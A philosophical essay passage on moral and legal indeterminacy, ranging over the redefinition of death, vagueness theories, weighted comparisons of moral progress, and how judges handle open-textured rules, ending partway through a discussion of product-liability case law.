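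After Einstein's discovery, physicists still had to choose how to use the word "mass". According to *On the concept of relativistic mass* (2007), more and more of them use it only for rest mass, though others passionately defend using it for relativistic mass. The two sides don't disagree about any prediction, because each can translate what the other says. Papineau calls such a choice "simply a matter of deciding how to use words". He gives the example of electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Scientists once wrongly took both for fluids, yet they kept the word "electricity" and dropped "caloric". Papineau suspects that the outcome depended on whether the innovators wanted to be seen as continuing the earlier work or breaking with it. He doesn't think this should worry a realist, because the choice of words came after the discovery and didn't change what had been discovered.

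Reclassifying Pluto depended even more on a decision. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Pluto that appeared to be slightly larger, so it was awkward to call one a planet and not the other. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto failed the last condition. An earlier draft had left that condition out and would have given the solar system twelve planets. The vote changed Pluto's classification without correcting any measurement of Pluto or adding to what astronomers knew about it.

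But the facts limited where the astronomers could draw the line. Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that even Mars has several thousand times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, whereas Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of the other bodies in its zone. Defining planets by this gap lets us infer something about how a body formed and what else is near it, which we couldn't do if we defined them by their names.

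### Making a promise more exact

Moral norms such as "keep your promises" are too general to settle many of the cases in which people need them. Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, thinks that paradigm cases, empirical data and practical experience have to help settle these cases. In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), Henry Richardson proposed addressing the problem by rewriting the norm. He thought that most norms have too many exceptions for people to deduce answers from them, and that when someone weighs one norm against another by intuition, other people have nothing to check.

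Specifying a norm, in Richardson's sense, means adding clauses about who must act, when, how or why. These clauses must be relevant to the general norm, and whatever satisfies the narrower norm must still satisfy the general one. The narrower norm should also fit with the person's other norms and judgements, as in reflective equilibrium.

We can work through a case that Dougherty mentions. Anna has promised to meet Ben at a restaurant at seven. Her train is cancelled, the next one will make her an hour late, and a taxi would cost £30. "Keep your promises" seems to require the taxi, but it would also seem to require a £900 helicopter. So Anna asks why her promise matters. It matters mostly because Ben has arranged his evening around it. She specifies the norm: "Keep a promise to meet someone if he is relying on it and the cost is not out of proportion to what he would lose. Otherwise, tell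 him at once." Then she phones him. If Ben is already at the restaurant and flies to Canada in the morning, she should take the taxi. If he is still at home and would be just as happy to eat at eight, he can release her from the promise.

This case shows all three ways of closing a question. The phone call reveals a fact. If Ben releases Anna, he changes what she owes him, much as the Swedes changed what drivers owed one another. The norm still doesn't fix the highest fare she must pay. She must pay £30 and need not pay £900, but the norm may not settle whether she must pay £90, and Dougherty thinks it implausible that the limit falls at an exact number of pence. If Anna sets herself a limit of £80, she closes that question by making a decision.

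A specification must preserve the purpose of the norm it narrows, so not every convenient exception counts as one. "Keep your promises unless something more enjoyable turns up" fails this test because Ben could not plan his evening around such a promise. It is harder to choose between a limit that depends on what Ben would lose and one that depends on what Anna earns, since both are relevant to promising and either could fit with the rest of Anna's views. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo 2016) discusses Richardson's method as a way to keep a stable connection between the foundations of an ethical theory and its verdicts on cases. In Anna's case, that connection rules out many bad answers but still leaves more than one possible answer.

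Anna could also begin with cases. She would clearly wrong Ben if she stayed at home to watch television, and she would clearly have an excuse if she broke her leg on the way. Suppose her babysitter cancels. This resembles the broken leg because it is not her fault, but it also resembles the cancelled train because she could bring the baby or pay a neighbour. If she decides that she should at least try the neighbour, she can compare later cases with this one. Doctors often diagnose in a similar way, by asking which typical illness a patient's symptoms most resemble, and judges compare cases with precedents.

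Comparing cases is difficult because any two resemble each other in some respects, and somebody has to decide which respects matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out an argument that good judges must rely on principles, if only implicitly, since otherwise their skill would be magic. Particularists reject the argument and think people can judge well without such principles. Beauchamp's *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* takes a middle position, arguing that principles leave room for judgement and that a judgement within them isn't arbitrary. This is sensible, but two people can stay within the principles and reach different verdicts. A doctor who has compared her patient with the wrong illness will usually find out when the treatment fails, but Anna has no similar way to find out that she compared the babysitter with the wrong case.

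### When a person is dead

For most of history, people's hearts, lungs and brains stopped working within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which organ's failure counted as death. In this respect, "dead" was like "heavier than" before Newton. The mechanical ventilator then created a case like that of the moon in Field's example. From the 1950s, doctors could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had stopped working, and it was no longer clear whether such a patient was alive.

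In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed to count patients as dead if they did not respond to anything, did not move or breathe on their own and had no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. The committee gave two reasons for a new definition, and neither was a discovery about death. Patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families and hospitals, and the old criteria caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Surgeons had first transplanted a human heart the year before.

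The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, wrote the new standard into the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) notes that the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission also took part. Under the Act, people are dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain", including the brain stem.

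This time a claim about the body supported the decision. The drafters believed that the brain holds the body's functions together, so that the rest of the body soon fails without it. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on a history of the Act from late 2025, says that this turned out to be wrong, since biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. Doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections, and her heart kept beating with the help of a ventilator until June 2018. During that time she was legally alive in New Jersey, though still legally dead in California. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2021) finds that state law and hospital practice vary on which medical standards to use, how to handle religious objections,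 and what to do when a family objects before the tests.

The Commission therefore set up a committee to revise the Act. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists some of the questions the committee faced. One concerned a hormone that regulates water in the body. The brain helps release this hormone, but the standard tests for brain death do not check whether the brain is still doing so. If helping to release it counts as a brain function, some patients whom doctors declare dead do not meet the Act's criteria as written. Another question was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". Roughly, a loss is irreversible if nothing could restore the function, and permanent if the function will not return because nobody will try to restore it. The difference matters when surgeons take organs a few minutes after a heart stops.

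One proposal in 2023 would have required only permanent coma and the loss of brain-stem reflexes and spontaneous breathing. A doctor writing in Scientific American supported a change along these lines, as did most of her colleagues who sent in comments, because it would make the law match what hospitals already do. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) replied that it would replace whole-brain death with partial brain death. A survey reported by Medical Xpress (2023) found support for revising the Act but deep division between medical organisations and patient advocacy groups over how to do so. That autumn the committee paused its work indefinitely. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, its leaders said they still hoped that "mid-level principles will become apparent". No revised Act has followed, so in 2026 the model law still has its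 1981 wording.

We can separate most of what happened into discoveries and a decision. Doctors discovered that patients who meet the tests for brain death do not wake up or breathe on their own again, and later that their bodies can keep working for years. Counting these patients as dead was a decision rather than a discovery, because a doctor could accept every scan and still call a warm body with a beating heart alive. The decision changed medical practice as well as the use of the word "dead", since doctors could then switch off ventilators and surgeons could take organs without legally killing anyone. The moral reasons for it included sparing families a hopeless wait and saving people who needed organs.

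When the claim that the brain holds the body together failed, most of the doctors who commented wanted to change the wording of the law and keep the practice. This suggests that the practice had depended in large part on the moral reasons all along.

Some people will say that there was a fact to find, and that the lawyers and doctors may have missed it. Someone can coherently believe that death is the moment the soul leaves the body and that no scan will ever detect it. Field points out that Einstein and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz agreed that no experiment could reveal whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein did not. Similarly, a believer in the soul and a doctor who thinks that "dead" has borderline cases can agree about every test but disagree about whether there is anything left to know.

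### What could take the place of measurement

Scientists also make decisions, sometimes for reasons as human as wanting to look like a rebel. But prediction and measurement constrain those decisions. If astronomers chose a useless definition of "planet", it would group together bodies with nothing else in common. If the physicists who fixed Avogadro's number had ignored a conflict between two methods, the conflict would have reappeared in the mass of a mole of carbon.

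The choice of words also matters less in physics. Physicists who disagree about what "mass" means can give each quantity its own name and continue their work. Lawmakers could try the same with "dead", and ask separately when doctors may switch off a ventilator, when surgeons may take a heart and when a widow inherits. This might well be an improvement, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether surgeons may take a heart from someone who is not yet dead in every sense, and they couldn't settle that by adopting new terms.

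Many realists would say that we can't settle borderline moral cases by redefining moral words, because the meanings of moral words don't shift with usage as those of other words do. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, discusses an example of Miriam Schoenfield's. It would be wrong to cut off someone's arm against his will to save one life, but permissible to do so to save a billion, and there are borderline cases in between. If another community called more men bald than we do, we would say that they meant something slightly different by "bald". But if they permitted more of these amputations than we do, we would think, as with Moral Twin Earth, that they disagreed with us and that one side might be mistaken. If so, a parliament that redefined "wrong" to allow amputations that save two lives would not make those amputations permissible.

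Sud's own view also leaves some questions to be settled by decision. He thinks a realist can hold that "wrong" is stable in this way and still vague, because it is indeterminate which of many precise properties it refers to. This requires a great many precise moral properties, each with a slightly different cut-off. Parliament could then be mistaken if it set the limit at one life or at a billion, but in borderline cases there would be no determinate fact for it to get wrong. This resembles the case of "mass", where the facts ruled out nearly every candidate and left physicists to choose between two.

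A realist still has to say what would reveal the mistake. Perhaps different kinds of moral reasoning can check one another, as Perrin's methods did. Anna concludes that she should pay £30 for the taxi both when she specifies her norm and when she compares cases. But both methods draw on her sense of what matters, so a fault in it would affect both results, whereas Perrin's methods had no such common source. It would be stronger evidence if people with very different upbringings reached the same verdict independently. The more than one hundred experts invited to help revise the law on death agreed about the clear cases, such as a body that has been cold for a day, but could not agree about the patients for whom the law was supposed to provide an answer.

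A sceptic will answer, with Quine, that ethics has no equivalent of measurement, and that the two communities' disagreement about amputations may be only a difference in attitudes. The sceptic can also accept that moral arguments often fail on the facts, since doctors rather than philosophers showed that the argument about the brain and the body failed.

This last point concedes something useful, because moral decisions nearly always rest on claims that people can check.

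New Jersey has made its exception for religious objectors since 1991. Researchers could compare it with neighbouring states to see how many families use the exception, how much it costs hospitals and whether fewer patients receive organs. The comparison might disprove predictions that the exception would cause chaos or have no effect. But it would not settle how much a family's religious beliefs should count against a patient's need for a heart.

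## What indeterminacy does to claims of moral progress

If nothing settles how much a family's religious beliefs should count against a patient's need for a heart, perhaps nothing settles whether New Jersey's exception was moral progress. The same doubt arises about larger changes, such as the move from villages to industrial cities, in which people gained some things and lost others. How far the doubt extends depends on what moral indeterminacy is, and philosophers have several rival theories of it.

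### How realists use indeterminacy

Indeterminacy helps moral realists answer an old argument from disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad, and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". In 1994 the realist Russ Shafer-Landau replied that some moral questions have objective answers, but others have no uniquely correct answer, and even perfectly informed and rational people would fail to agree about those. He examined moral vagueness at greater length in 1995. Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* quotes his 1994 reply and a later version by Derek Parfit. Parfit thought that people who quarrel over whether an act is wrong often assume it must be either wrong or not wrong, and that they might stop quarrelling if they gave up this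 assumption.

Enoch points out in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realists claim only that there are some objective moral truths, so they can give this reply. But the reply explains some disputes much better than others. If two people disagree about whether a fetus gains full moral status on day 100 or day 101, it is easy to believe that neither is right. Most people who argue about abortion are much further apart than that. Constantinescu also observes that people tend to feel torn about a borderline case, because there are strong reasons on each side, but someone who thinks abortion is murder is not torn. Parfit can say that such people wrongly assume there is an answer, but he still has to explain why each of them is so sure of a particular answer.

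### Four theories of a borderline case

In an example from Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park and is permitted to look away for one second but not for five minutes. As with the developing fetus, no single extra second seems to make the difference, so some lengths of time in between seem borderline, neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible.

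Epistemicists, who treat all vagueness as ignorance, think there is a hidden boundary, perhaps at 41.7 seconds. Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance by the way words get their meaning. If people had used "bald" slightly differently, its cut-off would have been slightly different, so someone who named the right number of hairs would only have been lucky. Schoenfield objects that moral realists can't use this explanation, because they shouldn't think that small changes in how people talk affect what "permissible" refers to. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the hidden boundary against several recent arguments and thinks that series of cases like Darryl's can teach us something about ethics. If he is right, every claim of moral progress is true or false, and what looks like indeterminacy is only uncertainty that is hard to resolve.

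Other philosophers think the indeterminacy comes from language. On their view, "permissible" could refer to many exact properties, one with a limit at 30 seconds, another at 31 and so on, and speakers have never settled which one they mean. Schoenfield tests this theory with a story about a pregnant woman, Cheryl, and her partner, who are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. An anthropologist brings them data on how people in their community use the word "permissible". If the word's reference depends on such details, the couple could discover that the abortion is permissible by studying the data overnight. Schoenfield thinks this is absurd, since nobody can resolve a moral doubt by counting how often people use a word.

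Abasnezhad replies in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) that the story depends on assuming the data could settle an indeterminate question. This objection is fair for cases that really are borderline, because if usage leaves a word's meaning open, a record of that usage will too. But the story still works if Cheryl's case is only near the edge of the borderline region. The folders could then show that it falls on the permissible side, and it would still be odd for her to learn this from a survey of usage. Wen accepts that the reference of moral words shifts with usage and argues that at least a minimal kind of moral realist can accept this too.

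Schoenfield concludes that if robust moral realism is true, moral reality itself is unsettled. On her view, some cases would still be borderline for someone who knew everything and spoke a perfect language, with just the words needed to describe how things fundamentally are. She reaches this conclusion by eliminating the alternatives and acknowledges that she offers no positive defence of it. Many philosophers will find it hard to accept. According to Keil (2013), in *Introduction*, Bertrand Russell, David Lewis and others argued that the idea of vagueness in the world doesn't make sense, though a growing minority has tried to make sense of it. Someone who agrees with Russell and Lewis could reject Schoenfield's conclusion and instead give up either robust realism or moral vagueness.

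Sud thinks that realists don't have to make this choice. He suggests that the role of "wrong" in blaming people and deciding what to do fixes what the word refers to, so it keeps its meaning when usage shifts. On his view the word is still vague, because several exact properties fit that role equally well. Schoenfield had considered a view like this and argued that it makes the world vague, because even perfect speakers would face the same indeterminacy. Sud answers with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". Suppose we stipulate that one refers to electrons and the other to quarks, but never say which is which. The question "Is this particle an elecuark?" then has no determinate answer, but nobody would infer that particles are vague. Sud concludes that Schoenfield's test should use only languages in which every word refers to something definite, which seems right.

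Expressivists need another account because they don't think moral words describe moral properties. Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, argued that they cannot give one. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, proposes that a moral question is indeterminate when no inquiry could resolve it. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Darryl may look away for 40 seconds if he could learn and reflect forever without settling the question. Gamester (2021) used indeterminacy to answer a charge of smugness like the one Andy Egan brought against Simon Blackburn. When two reasonable moral outlooks disagree fundamentally, it can be indeterminate which is correct, so neither side has a guarantee that it is right.

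### Constantinescu's dilemma

Constantinescu argues that vagueness is a particular problem for non-naturalists. These realists, such as Shafer-Landau, think that moral properties are not natural properties. They also think that moral facts give people reasons to act, and that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some natural respect.

In Constantinescu's example, a psychotherapist named Abe has promised to spend Saturday with his family when a desperate patient calls. It is clearly permissible for Abe to spend one hour with the patient and clearly impermissible to spend eight. Suppose two hours is a borderline case. The non-naturalist must say that permissibility is either a vague property or a sharp one.

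If impermissibility is a vague property, the non-naturalist must explain how a property can be vague. Perhaps speakers' habits help determine its imprecise boundaries, but then some moral facts depend on human minds, which realists deny. Or perhaps it covers a loose range of exact properties, as blue covers many shades. But acts can be impermissible because they break a promise, injure someone or deceive someone. Constantinescu doubts that such different acts share a single property, unless it is one that we could reduce to natural properties. Naturalists such as Boyd can accept that reduction.

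Suppose instead that permissibility is sharp and Abe's limit is exactly four hours, so that he acts wrongly if he stays a nanosecond longer. Since he could never discover this limit, it is hard to see how it could give him a reason to leave. A non-naturalist may answer that a perfect reasoner would know where the limit was. So Constantinescu imagines Mia, who gains this ability. She praises Abe for leaving a nanosecond before the limit, but would have blamed him for leaving a nanosecond after it. Constantinescu thinks such a tiny natural difference should not make a large moral difference.

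That is the weakest step in his argument. Small differences sometimes do have large effects, as when one more kilogram brings down a bridge. Mia also doesn't have to blame Abe much. She could think he acted wrongly once he passed the limit, but that his fault was too slight to mention and would have grown with every minute he stayed. So non-naturalists can accept sharp moral properties if they are willing to believe in boundaries that no ordinary person could find. On that view too, any claim of moral progress is either true or false.

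### When argument runs out

Ronald Dworkin was an American philosopher who thought that even hard legal cases almost always have right answers. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he insists that when our arguments don't settle a question, we are left with uncertainty, not indeterminacy. His warning applies to all these theories. Suppose Clara, a historian, wants to know whether people became freer when they moved from villages to industrial cities. After months of work, she finds good arguments on both sides and can't say which are stronger. She can truthfully report that she is uncertain. But if she says there is no answer, she is making a further claim about freedom. That claim is as ambitious as saying that people became freer or that they didn't, so it needs its own argument.

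Constantinescu notes that Dworkin also thought there was always a fact about what a person should do. We can accept the warning without agreeing with him about that. The warning is easy to ignore because "there's no right answer" sounds modest, but someone who says it is claiming to know that nobody will ever find one.

Darryl's case provides a good argument for indeterminacy, since it is hard to believe that any single second makes the difference. Clara might try another. Suppose she thinks that neither way of life left people freer. If the two were equal, then any small gain in freedom, such as the repeal of one petty village rule, would make the villagers freer than the city-dwellers. If she still can't say which group is freer after that gain, then the two were not equal. But this doesn't prove that there is no answer, because she may not have known which group was freer to begin with.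 She would do better to argue from what freedom is. If it has several parts, and neither the idea of freedom nor our reasons for valuing it determines how to weigh them against each other, there may be no answer to which group was freer.

The distinction also matters to anyone who has to act, because more evidence doesn't help when it is indeterminate what to do. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, J. Robert G. Williams surveys the kinds of guidance a moral theory could give in such cases.

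### Gains in one value and losses in another

Some philosophers distrust large claims of progress because of doubts about Clara's question. The Swedish philosopher Dan Egonsson writes that people who think moral values can be incommensurable will probably reject any "comprehensive judgment about progress in morality". If neither of two states is better than the other, there seems to be no progress between them. In *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress*, Andersson tries to remove this worry, starting with three ways of understanding it that he takes from Musschenga and Meynen.

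They first suggest that two states may be incomparable even in a single respect, such as freedom, because modern life has brought both gains and losses of freedom. Andersson replies that gains and losses alone don't make things incomparable. A badminton player improves with practice, gets worse when she injures a tendon, and improves again when it heals, but at each point we can still ask whether she plays better than when she started. The difficulty arises when freedom has several parts, such as freedom of speech and freedom of religion, and nothing determines how to combine them.

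Musschenga and Meynen also consider the idea that a gain in one value may be unable to make up for a loss in another, as economic growth cannot make up for lost lives. Andersson thinks this raises the same difficulty, because we again lack a way to combine the values. Finally, Musschenga and Meynen suggest that values such as pleasure and fairness may have no common unit of measurement. Andersson answers that we need a unit only to say *how much* progress there has been. We can say that there has been some progress if we can rank the later state above the earlier one.

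His solution is to make comparisons more specific. Following Ruth Chang, he holds that every comparison is a comparison in some respect. It makes no sense to ask whether Mozart was simply better than Michelangelo, though one of them may have been better at chess. If nobody can say whether a society has become freer, we can ask about personal freedom or women's emancipation, and those questions may well have answers.

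This is sensible advice, but it doesn't fully answer Egonsson's worry about *comprehensive* judgements. It can also make progress too easy to find, because a defender of almost any change could pick out a respect in which things improved. An opponent could likewise pick out a decline, as matchmakers who prized small feet could have done when families stopped binding feet. So we need to choose respects that matter morally, preferably before looking at the results.

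Andersson's second answer, for someone who insists on asking about freedom as a whole, is that if the later state is not determinately better, then there clearly has not been progress, "or at least it is indeterminate" whether there has. These are different conclusions. On the first, anyone who claims progress is wrong, while on the second, both claiming and denying it go beyond the facts.

Rønnow-Rasmussen raises a further problem. Suppose you can spend your salary on a hobby, which would be good for you, or give some of it to charity, which would be good in itself. He doubts that there is any unbiased standpoint from which to compare the two. Andersson admits that his solution doesn't solve this problem, but he argues that it is a problem for ethics as a whole and not specifically for moral progress. That seems right, but if Rønnow-Rasmussen is also right, we still can't add up all the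 good in a society's history.

### Four societies and a range of weights

A numerical example shows which claims we can make when values compete. Suppose we give a society one score for freedom and another for community. Village life, state A, scores 4 for freedom and 6 for community, or (4, 6). After the move to the cities, the society is in state B, with scores of (7, 4). It may then change to state C (5, 6.5) or state D (3.8, 5.9).

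Let *w* be the weight we give to freedom and 1 − *w* the weight we give to community. Suppose moral argument rules out values of *w* below 0.3 or above 0.7, but nothing favours one value over another in the remaining range. Each value in that range is a *sharpening*, an admissible way of making the comparison exact. A change is determinate progress if it is a gain at every admissible weight, and determinate decline if it is a loss at every one. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the change is progress.

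From A to B, freedom rises by 3 and community falls by 2, so the overall gain is

3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 2

The change is a loss of 0.5 if freedom has a weight of 0.3 and a gain of 1.5 if it has a weight of 0.7. We can work out the other changes the same way, checking only the two ends of the range, because the value of each change rises or falls steadily as *w* increases.

| Change | Overall gain | At *w* = 0.3 | At *w* = 0.7 | Verdict |
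|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5*w* − 2 | −0.5 | +1.5 | Indeterminate |
| B to C | 2.5 − 4.5*w* | +1.15 | −0.65 | Indeterminate |
| B to D | 1.9 − 5.1*w* | +0.37 | −1.67 | Indeterminate |
| A to C | 0.5 + 0.5*w* | +0.65 | +0.85 | Determinate progress |
| A to D | −0.1 − 0.1*w* | −0.13 | −0.17 | Determinate decline |

If the society goes from A to B and then to C, it has made determinate progress, although neither step was determinate progress. If community matters more, the move to the cities was a loss, and the next change more than made up for it. If freedom matters more, the move was a large gain, and the next change reversed only part of it. Either way, the society ends up better off than it began, so a historian could know that it had progressed even though there is no fact about when it did.

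The move from A through B to D is more worrying. Neither step is determinately for the worse, but D is worse than A in both freedom and community. Citizens who accept any reform that isn't clearly worse than what they have now could approve both steps and end up with less of everything they care about. Andersson suggests that incommensurability may even encourage people to seek a state that is determinately better than an earlier one. If the citizens at B accepted only changes that were determinately better than B, they would avoid D, but they would also reject C. To tell C from D, they must also compare each proposal with village life.

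The example also shows that incommensurable states need not be equal. C is determinately better than A but not determinately better than B. If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B.

If freedom and community can't be measured in units, we can't calculate the weighted sums, but we can still reach the verdicts on C and D. C is better than A in both respects and D is worse in both, so rankings are enough. Andersson mentions a similar possibility in connection with Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that people need to live well. If a society improves in all ten, nobody has to weigh them against one another. But determinate progress doesn't require a gain in everything. If the move to the cities had reduced community only to 5.5, the move would still have been a net gain of at least 0.55 at every admissible weight. That verdict does require at least a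 rough idea of how large the gains and losses are.

The verdicts don't depend on exactly where the admissible weights begin. It would be silly to claim that 0.3 is admissible and 0.299 is not, but whether the move from A to B is progress remains indeterminate unless the lowest admissible weight rises above 0.4.

### Was the new limit learned or stipulated?

Now suppose people come to think freedom must count for at least half. The move from A to B is a gain of 0.5 at a weight of 0.5, and a larger gain at higher weights, so it becomes determinate progress. The move from B to D becomes determinate decline, while it remains indeterminate whether the move from B to C is progress.

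If people *learned* that freedom counts for at least half, the move to the cities was progress all along. The lower weights were never admissible, and anyone who called the matter indeterminate was wrong. If they *stipulated* the new limit, as a parliament might for an official index, they have only adopted a standard by which the move counts as progress. MacFarlane argues in *Vagueness as Indecision* that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. This suggests that people who draw a line are making up their minds, not correcting a mistake.

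To show that they had learned something, people would need to give a reason that had force before they changed their minds, for instance that a community is worth much less to people who are not free to leave it. A villager who valued community highly could recognise that reason and might be persuaded by it. It is not enough that people who grew up in cities find it obvious that freedom matters more. If the society had stayed in its villages, people might have become equally sure that freedom should count for no more than 0.39. The move to the cities would then have looked like determinate decline, and each society would approve of its own path without having discovered anything.

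A discovery about the scores is much easier to recognise. Suppose researchers find that city-dwellers had more friends and neighbours to rely on than anyone thought, so that B should score 5 for community instead of 4. The gain from A to B is then 4*w* − 1, which is positive at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. The move to the cities is now determinate progress because of this finding, although the weights haven't changed.

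### Which claims of progress survive

Many familiar claims of moral progress survive indeterminacy because the gains outweigh the losses on any reasonable weighting. When foot-binding ended, mothers and daughters may have lost a shared custom, and some women may have lost the satisfaction of doing it well. Nobody could reasonably think that these losses outweigh the crippling of millions of girls. Similarly, we don't need an exact theory of justice to say that abolishing slavery was progress, even though slaveholders lost income. Claims of progress in a single respect also survive. If women in some country can now own property and vote, they have more legal rights than before, whatever has happened to community life.

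The claims of moral progress that become indeterminate are mostly sweeping ones. It may well be indeterminate whether life today is morally better overall than life in 1700, and whether we could rank every society from worst to best. A claim that a society made steady progress can be indeterminate even when the society plainly progressed in the end, because it may be indeterminate whether some of the steps along the way were improvements. Indeterminacy also affects claims about the amount of progress. The change from A to C is certainly a gain, but there is no fact about whether the gain is nearer to 0.65 or to 0.85.

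Indeterminacy that undermines a claim of moral progress also undermines the opposite claim of decline. If it is indeterminate whether the move to the cities was progress, it is also indeterminate whether it was decline, so a pessimist who says that modern life has corrupted everyone is in no better position than the optimist.

Indeterminacy does not make moral progress relative. Suppose one culture gives freedom a weight of 0.7 and another gives it 0.3. A relativist would say that each culture is right, by its own standards, about whether the move from A to B is progress. If the matter is indeterminate, neither is right to assert its verdict, because each has treated one admissible weighting as the only one.

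The difference between relativism and indeterminacy is even clearer where the answer is determinate. A culture might value obedience and think freedom is bad for people. By its standards, the change from A to C might be a decline, and the relativist has to accept that this is true for that culture. Someone who believes only in indeterminacy can say that the culture is mistaken, since no admissible weighting treats freedom as bad.

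But whether a claim of moral progress holds then depends on what makes a weighting admissible. A realist will say that moral facts rule some weightings out. Philip Kitcher would presumably ask which weightings could survive a discussion among everyone affected. If the only answer is that each culture decides for itself which weightings to allow, the relativist is right.

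## Whether law shows progress in moral reasoning

Court records are a good place to look for evidence of whether people have learned to reason better about right and wrong. A judge has to rule for one side, even on a moral question that a philosopher could conclude has no determinate answer. She also has to give reasons, and later judges can read them and see how well they have held up.

### Vehicles in the park

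The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why some legal cases are open by imagining a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to a family car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart said that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that their words leave some unforeseen cases unsettled. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two causes for this. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, and so they don't fully know what they want. A council that bans vehicles wants a quiet, safe park, but it may never have asked itself how much quiet it would give up for children with toy cars. When a child brings one, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the council's aim more definite. Hart thought that judges in such cases make a little new law.

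Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, asked in 1958 about veterans who mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it would be odd to say that the veterans had broken the rule against vehicles in the park. So a case can be unsettled even when the rule's wording clearly applies.

Ronald Dworkin thought that judges in hard cases look for an answer the law already contains. In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a teenager, poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused to let Palmer inherit, because nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that this principle was already part of the law, although no legislature had passed it. He thought a judge should look for the principles that fit past decisions and show those decisions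 in their best moral light. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and learning, who would nearly always find that one answer was better than its rivals.

Dworkin's thesis depends on morality as well as law. If freedom and community can be weighed in several admissible ways, Hercules may find two interpretations that fit the past equally well, each better on some weightings. Dworkin replied that ties would be very rare because a mature legal system contains so much material, and he insisted that saying there is no answer needs its own argument.

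### How much the law leaves open

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s, and the critical legal scholars who followed them in the 1970s, believed the law leaves far more open than Hart thought. *Legal Indeterminacy* (Leiter 1995) gives a careful version of this claim, on which the law is indeterminate in a case if all the legal reasons, properly used, would justify more than one outcome. Legal reasons include the sources of law, the proper ways of interpreting those sources and classifying facts, and the reasoning that leads from rules and facts to a decision. For example, the realist Karl Llewellyn showed in 1950 that the accepted maxims for reading statutes come in opposing pairs, such as one that forbids judges to go beyond the text and another that lets them do so to carry out the statute's purpose.

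Some critical scholars went further and claimed that a judge can justify any result in any case. In *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, Solum (1987) answers them by comparing the set of all imaginable rulings with the set of rulings that a judge could reconcile with the law. The law is determinate if the second set contains exactly one ruling, and indeterminate if the two sets are the same. It is "underdeterminate" if it excludes some rulings but leaves a choice. One critic had argued that the rule that an American president must be at least 35 stands for a principle of maturity, so a court could allow a precocious 34-year-old to serve. Solum replies that a court still couldn't allow an immature eleven-year-old to serve. He adds that some cases are easy. For example, no competent judge could find that the opening paragraph of his article slanders the novelist Gore Vidal. Ken Kress made the same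 point in 1989 when he remarked that he had not broken the antitrust laws by writing his first paragraph.

Leiter accepts that there are easy cases but thinks they tell us very little, since nobody would sue over them. People mostly go to court when each side has a decent argument, so cases the law leaves open are overrepresented there. Learning that the law excluded many absurd rulings is also little comfort to someone who lost a case the law would have allowed her to win.

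Leiter is right about this, so court records mostly show cases where the law is disputed. They rarely include the many quarrels that people drop because the answer is obvious, though those may account for most of the moral agreement.

### From a coach to a snail

Edward Levi, a legal scholar who later became US attorney general, used the law on defective products to show how judges can change a rule while saying that they are applying it. In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), he described a cycle in which judges notice similarities between cases, form a category to cover them, and then spend years sorting new cases into or out of it. Eventually the category contains such different things that its name is no longer useful, and judges replace it.

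The first case is *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842). A mail coach broke down and left its driver, Winterbottom, lame for life. Wright had promised the Postmaster General, not Winterbottom, that he would keep the coach in repair, so an English court held that Winterbottom could not sue him. One judge, Baron Alderson, warned that if the court went one step beyond the contract, there would be no reason not to go fifty.

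Judges made an exception for things that are dangerous in themselves. In 1816 an English court made a man pay after he sent a young servant to fetch a loaded gun and she shot a child. In 1852 New York's highest court ruled against a dealer who had labelled belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. Mrs Thomas, who became very ill after taking it, could sue him even though her family had bought it from a local druggist. But in 1851 an English court rejected the claim of a woman burned when a lamp exploded, reasoning that lamps are not dangerous by nature.

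Over the next sixty years, New York's judges decided that the exception did not cover a circular saw's flywheel or a steam boiler, but did cover a ninety-foot scaffold, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn. It is hard to see how a coffee urn is more like a poison than a steam boiler is.

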